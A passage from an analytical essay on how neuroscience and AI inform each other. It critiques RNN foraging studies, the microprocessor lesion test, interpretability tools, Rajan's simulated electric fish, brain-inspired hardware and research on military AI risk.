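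They built ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, and has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and escape predators. At each step it earns 0.5 points if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and loses 0.2 points for each one that is below. The layout changes every time, so the agent can't memorize one map.

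The agents were RNNs with 512 units and no separate component for simulating the results of their actions, which made them "model-free". They first explored in widening loops, much as ants and bees do, and later went directly back to food they had found. A statistical analysis of these return trips showed that the agents favoured places where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. For about the first 20,000 rounds of training, the agents mostly waited near the starting point, and then their behaviour changed abruptly. The later changes in strategy were only partly visible in the reward curves.

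The researchers then trained a simple linear decoder to estimate an agent's position from the activity of its network. The decoder did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future. They describe this as evidence of memory and planning that emerge without a model of the world.

The word "emerge" seems too strong given one of their own experiments. They had also trained the network to report its position, and when they removed this objective, the decoder did no better than chance. The record of position therefore seems to have come from the extra training, not from foraging alone. The agents probably did use it, since without the objective they performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Planning is harder to establish, because an agent that follows a regular route has a predictable future position whether or not it plans ahead. A stronger test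 would be to alter the position recorded in the network partway through a run and see whether the agent changes course.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues reject the idea that such agents are too complex for neuroscience's tools. They argue that brains are at least as complex, so tools that fail on a fully accessible agent would have limited value for understanding brains. This is a fair challenge to neuroscientists, but it doesn't rule out that the tools work poorly on both agents and brains.

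### The microprocessor test

That possibility worried Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied neuroscience's standard analyses to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they could follow each of its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

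Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to only some of the games, so a researcher might conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor". But each transistor only helps to carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any one game. An analysis of the chip's wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types although physically there is only one. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but fell far short of what an electrical engineering student knows about a processor.

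Defenders of these methods can point out that artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, because researchers can record every unit and change any connection exactly. But Jonas and Kording had the same access to the chip and still couldn't explain how it worked. The choice of experiments matters more than the access. Jonas and Kording thought they might have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had performed a single operation over and over. People who train RNNs can arrange that, as Sussillo and Barak did with the three-bit memory. Fixed-point analysis also describes the activity of the whole network, so it is less likely to produce anything like a Donkey Kong transistor.

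Jonas and Kording recommended trying methods first on systems whose workings are already known, and Huang and colleagues tested InputDSA this way. These precautions answer much of the objection for small RNNs that perform one task, but they help less with a language model, which uses the same parts for a huge variety of tasks.

### From RNNs to language models

Fixed-point analysis doesn't transfer easily to today's language models, most of which are transformers. An RNN applies the same update repeatedly, so we can ask where its activity will settle, but a transformer passes each piece of text through layers with different weights. To compare brains with transformers, *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) separates input-driven from self-generated change, much as InputDSA does. It also points out that for any recurrent network there is a one-way network with matching behaviour, so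 behaviour alone can't show whether brains and transformers have similar dynamics.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, have instead borrowed neuroscience's style of experiment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes one technique. Researchers record activity while a model processes one prompt, then insert it while the model processes another. If the answer changes accordingly, the inserted activity probably carried the relevant information. This technique has helped researchers find where a model stores certain facts.

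Sometimes, however, researchers can change a stored fact by editing a part of the model other than the one where they located it. Some models contain several groups of components that do the same job, and when researchers switch off one part, others may take over its work. Jonas and Kording had warned of the same problem in brains, where healthy regions can compensate for damaged ones. Exact interventions on a language model are therefore easier to perform than to interpret. Martin Schrimpf, who compares AI models with the brain, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025): "We have all the information with these models. It's just very difficult to parse."

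Many researchers lack full information about the models they study. Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that companies rarely share the internals of their models, and share versions saved during training even less often. Outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model, so they usually can't take the obvious precaution against solution degeneracy, which is to train a network several times and check which parts of the explanation hold each time.

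Neuroscience and interpretability research do share one important tool, the sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Demba Ba's essay for the Kempner Institute, *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), starts from the fact that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. His group and its collaborators used sparse autoencoders to separate the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for how valuable an event was and another for how much it stood out.

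Sparse autoencoders later became popular for interpreting language models. Ba calls this incidental, so the two fields seem to have developed in parallel rather than AI researchers copying neuroscientists. He also doubts whether the features the method finds are the true ones, since a person usually has to decide what each one means. He suggests that both fields should study puzzles and games, because their clear rules limit the ways a brain or a model could be solving them. This is close to the remedy Jonas and Kording wanted for their chip.

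Interpretability also matters to neuroscientists who use language models to study the brain. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Mariya Toneva (2026) gives an example from her own research. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva and her colleagues suspected that this was because words with more letters tend to have more sounds, rather than because the models process speech as the brain does. When they located and disrupted a model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

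Toneva concludes that AI models can serve neuroscience as model organisms, like mice or fruit flies, but only once researchers have worked out what the models compute. She also proposes "brain-tuning", or further training a language model on brain recordings from people listening to stories or watching films. Tuned models predict brain activity better for new people and new stories, and they rely on more than word length. Researchers will still have to look inside them, because a tuned model could be exploiting another, unnoticed correlation.

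## What brain research can offer AI, and the Kempner Institute's mission

Brain-tuning gives researchers a better model of the brain. The Kempner Institute, which hired Rajan as its first faculty member, has built its public mission partly on the separate premise that brain research can also produce better AI.

### Rajan's account of the institute and the institute's own

In her December 2023 interview with Caruso, Rajan explained the institute's appeal mostly in terms of training. Learning both biology and quantitative analysis had taken her a long time, and she expected the institute to help others learn them faster. She said the institute tells young researchers that "we don't care about traditional labels" and that it will teach them whatever languages a big problem requires.

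She takes a similar view of computational neuroscience, whose barriers to entry she called "completely made up". She said that nobody needs an advanced degree in mathematics to work in the field, and that inscrutable papers keep out people who could help. Her lab turns some of its papers into comic strips for high-school students. Rajan did not predict in the interview what future AI systems will need.

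The Kempner Institute's *Computational Neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan* (2023), which announced her appointment that September, describes the "bold premise" that the next generation of AI "will require the same principles that our brains use" for fast, flexible reasoning. By February 2025, the description of the institute below The Harvard Gazette's article on electric fish was milder. It said future innovations in AI "will take inspiration from" the brain's principles, and it replaced the "bold premise" with a "guiding principle" that natural and artificial intelligence share important characteristics.

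Neither text gives a reason for the change, which may just be an editor's preference, but the 2025 claim is much weaker. The 2023 version would be false if someone built the next generation of AI on other principles, while the 2025 version would be true even if only a few engineers borrowed a few ideas from the brain, as some always have.

Even the 2023 wording does not mean that AI needs neuroscience. If engineers found by trial and error a way of storing memories that brains also use, their system would depend on one of the brain's principles, but they would have built it without help from neuroscientists. Rajan's remark to Science News that AI researchers need insights from neuroscience is the stronger claim in this respect, because it is about where the ideas come from.

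### The Paris debate, four years on

Speakers at the July 2022 debate in Paris, held at the conference of the Federation of European Neuroscience Societies, took several positions on how closely the two fields belong together. Rajan's expectation of "a pile of models" was more modest than that of Andrew Saxe of University College London, who, according to Chorghay, hoped for a "comprehensive quantitative framework of intelligence". Saxe was optimistic partly because the mathematics of deep learning had progressed and recordings could follow large numbers of neurons as an animal learns. He also noted that learning algorithms developed for language often work well for vision and hearing.

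Rajan's profile on the Kempner Institute's website, *Kanaka Rajan*, sounds closer to Saxe. It gives her lab's aim as "unifying theories about the foundations of natural and artificial intelligence". The plural "theories" could still mean a collection of separate theories, but this describes the same research much more ambitiously.

AI progress since 2022 hasn't settled the disagreement between Rajan and Saxe. AI systems have become far more capable without anyone first producing either kind of theory of intelligence.

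AI systems now write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Both tasks involve combining ideas in new ways, one of the human abilities that Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist at the Collège de France, cited when he said that "brains are better than any machines for now". He also cited language and learning from very few examples. His general claim is out of date, though he did say "for now", and a narrower version of his point about learning still holds. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

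Jane Wang, a researcher at DeepMind, said her experience with large models suggested that the properties of the training data mattered more than fine biological detail, such as the roles of different cell types. So far she has been proved right. One possible reason, raised in the debate, is that brains have to economise on wiring and energy, whereas an AI system can draw on resources from far outside its immediate surroundings. Some of the brain's intricate structure may therefore solve problems that a data centre doesn't have. Wang's point doesn't make network design unimportant, however, since the transformer was itself a new design.

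Claudia Clopath of Imperial College London gave the most specific example of something AI might borrow from the brain. A network that learns a new task often loses its ability to do an earlier one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Brains seem to protect old memories in several ways, such as replaying activity during sleep, and Clopath suggested building such mechanisms into AI. She also acknowledged that AI researchers had often got better results by moving away from biology. In February 2025, Science News still described standard deep-learning networks as frozen once training ends, so they avoid forgetting only because their weights no longer change.

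### Simulated electric fish

The institute's main example of Rajan's work helping AI is a project on Peter's elephantnose fish, which lives in muddy water in western and central Africa. The fish emits weak electric pulses to sense its surroundings, and other fish can detect them. The pulses are identical, so a fish can vary its signals only by changing their timing. Rajan asked in The Harvard Gazette how the fish can "run a whole society based on just pulses."

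Her team built simulated fish that had to survive to pass on their characteristics to the next generation, and did not program them to compete or cooperate. The Gazette reports that the population was more likely to evolve competitive behaviour when the team made food less reliable.

The Gazette doesn't say how many fish the simulation contained or how often the team repeated it, and both numbers matter. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes related simulations led by Aaron Walsman, who also works with Rajan on the fish simulation. In small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes evolved and then disappeared because of chance events early on. Larger worlds, with tens of thousands of agents, gave steadier results. A difference between reliable and unreliable food in a few small simulations could therefore be due to chance.

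In the lab's fuller account of its fish, *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*, Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the agents by reinforcement learning instead of evolving them. Each agent was an RNN that could move, emit a pulse or bite. It gained reward for finding food and lost reward in fights, but got none for communicating, cooperating or attacking.

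Like real fish, the agents approached a target along curved paths, while agents with direct line-of-sight information went straight. The gaps between the fish-like agents' pulses also followed a pattern similar to that of real fish, with many short gaps and a few very long ones, although the numbers didn't match exactly.

The researchers then interfered with the agents' senses. An agent can detect nearby food by how the food distorts the agent's own pulses or those of its neighbours. Groups ate far less when agents couldn't use their neighbours' pulses to detect food, but losing the use of their own pulses made no significant difference. When the researchers silenced one agent in a pair, the pair ate less in total. So the agents had come to depend on one another's signals, although each was rewarded only for its own success.

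Larger agents also bit smaller ones more often and ate more. Singh and colleagues call this dominance "emergent", but they had built in some of the conditions for it by making size affect an agent's top speed and having the larger agent lose less reward in a fight. They also trained several versions of the system and chose one to analyse partly because size affected how much food its agents got, so the unequal division of food in that version is not very surprising.

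Neither this study nor a related conference poster confirms the result about unreliable food. Singh and colleagues varied how the food was laid out. Agents ate more when it was in patches than when it was spread evenly, with no significant difference in inequality. Lu, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent small-group foraging under variable group size, food scarcity, and sensory capabilities* that scarcity widened the differences in how much agents ate, particularly in competitive settings. This finding is closer to the result about unreliable food, but scarce food can still be reliable.

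The project suggests a sensible test for teams of AI agents that share a limited resource, such as computing time. Their builders could make the supply erratic and see whether the agents start to work against one another.

Nobody has shown that the findings carry over to teams of AI agents, and the studies didn't test whether anything learned from the fish improves such teams. Each simulated fish pursues its own food, while engineers usually give a team of AI agents a shared goal and let them communicate in sentences. Walsman says his evolving agents are not meant to provide a new way of engineering AI in the near term. Rajan's reason for studying a society that runs on pulses is that it is "intrinsically interesting", which seems a better justification at this stage than usefulness to AI engineering.

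### Does AI still need neuroscience?

In Science News, Rajan gives specific examples of brain-inspired AI. One is the liquid neural network, which Ramin Hasani, Daniela Rus and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology based on the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons but keeps learning as it explores. The researchers wrote equations that imitate how its neurons respond to changing information, and their network can keep adjusting its parameters after training.

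In 2023 they tested how well several networks could pilot a drone towards a red chair in places unlike the woods where the networks had trained. The smallest liquid network, with 34 artificial neurons and about 12,000 parameters, did better than a standard network with about 250,000. This is good evidence that an idea from biology can help with a particular problem. The researchers' company, Liquid AI, later scaled the approach up to a language model with 7 billion parameters and reported that it beat typical models of the same size. But Liquid AI doesn't make any of today's strongest language models.

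Rajan called the method for solving the equations "remarkable", but warned that constant adaptation makes the networks "computationally intensive". She was also cautious about the theory of Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of Numenta, that small columns of cells in the neocortex are the main drivers of intelligence. She said most neuroscientists think intelligence involves many interacting brain systems. She seems more confident that AI needs neuroscience than she is about any particular idea from neuroscience.

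The case for borrowing from the brain is stronger for energy use. In a spiking neural network, each neuron stays silent until its input crosses a threshold, so only a small part of the network is active at once. Chips designed for these networks also store data and compute in the same place, which reduces the need to move data back and forth. On one video task, Intel's Loihi 2 chip used 1/150th of the energy a graphics processor needed to run the ordinary version of the algorithm. According to an essay in The Transmitter, brains also tolerate a lot of noise, with up to 90% of spikes failing to release any neurotransmitter at a synapse. Digital computers use energy to keep every 0 distinct from every 1, so algorithms that can cope with errors might save much of that energy.

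These savings come from small tasks, and in early 2025 such chips were not part of mainstream AI. Engineers can also save energy without consulting neuroscientists. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did so partly by dividing its network into sections that activate separately. Still, a design may go unused because it doesn't suit the available hardware, which Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, calls the "hardware lottery". Deep learning, for example, wasn't widely adopted until researchers could run it on graphics processors. The success of today's models therefore doesn't prove that brain-like designs are worse.

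Capable AI can be built without much understanding of the brain. In 2017, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind argued that understanding biological brains "could play a vital role in building intelligent machines" (Woods, 2026, *Using Deep Learning to Uncover the Brain*). Christopher Wang, a graduate student at MIT, told Woods that Hassabis and others have since "backed off on that stance". Wang thinks AI researchers built intelligent systems while completely bypassing the principles behind human language processing.

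Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, developed in the 1950s, was a simplified model of how nerve cells communicate, and its design helped inspire deep learning. But this early influence doesn't show whether engineers need new findings from neuroscience now.

The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) presents a citation analysis that found the connection between the fields is real and gaining momentum but needs widening. A commentary listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page replies that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence. This is plausible because engineers can use an idea from a textbook without citing the research behind it. A citation can also be a mere courtesy, so counts in either direction are weak evidence of whether AI would have progressed more slowly without neuroscience.

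David Sussillo, who helped develop fixed-point analysis and has worked at both Google Brain and Meta, knows neuroscience and AI well. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (October 2026), an interview with him, says in its introduction that the fields have taken "divergent paths". Its caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term. The description of a podcast with him, Metacast's *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, makes the stronger claim that studying the brain may be "the only way out of AI's current limitations", though this is the podcast's wording and not necessarily his.

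The same podcast covered the main opposing argument, Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat systems built on researchers' own ideas about how minds work. Language models fit this pattern well. The argument is consistent with neuroscience suggesting a better general method, but it counts against copying the brain's details.

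Christopher Wang thinks the two fields could come "full circle" by another route. Researchers might one day train a model on so much brain data that it simulates a brain, producing a new kind of AI. They would need neuroscientists to collect the data, but perhaps not to explain it. Getting enough data would be a serious obstacle. Wang and his colleagues' Brain Treebank contains recordings from electrodes inside the brains of ten people watching about 43 hours of films.

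Rajan's claim is therefore too strong if it means AI can't become more capable without neuroscience. It is more reasonable if improving AI "truly" means making it use less energy or learn continually from little data, although engineers may find their own ways to do both. AI researchers may have a greater need for help understanding the models they already have. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* has the heading "LLMs need YOU!" in its notes on a talk to neuroscientists by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

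### Rajan on military AI

Rajan has also written about the dangers of AI, mainly in war. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), which she wrote with a team that includes Shayne Longpre, argues that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons reduces casualties and so makes war politically easier to wage. The team considers this a nearer risk than superintelligence because it requires fewer assumptions about future technology. They also argue that military use threatens the free exchange of ideas in AI research. A follow-up, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), explains that armies can easily adapt civilian AI, which gives governments a reason to restrict what researchers publish and where they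 travel. Exports of AI hardware were already controlled, and the paper predicts similar limits on software and algorithms. It proposes closer oversight of any weapon system that depends on machine learning and has some autonomy in choosing targets or advising on lethal force, even if a person supervises it, because definitions that cover only "fully autonomous" weapons would miss most of the systems already in use.
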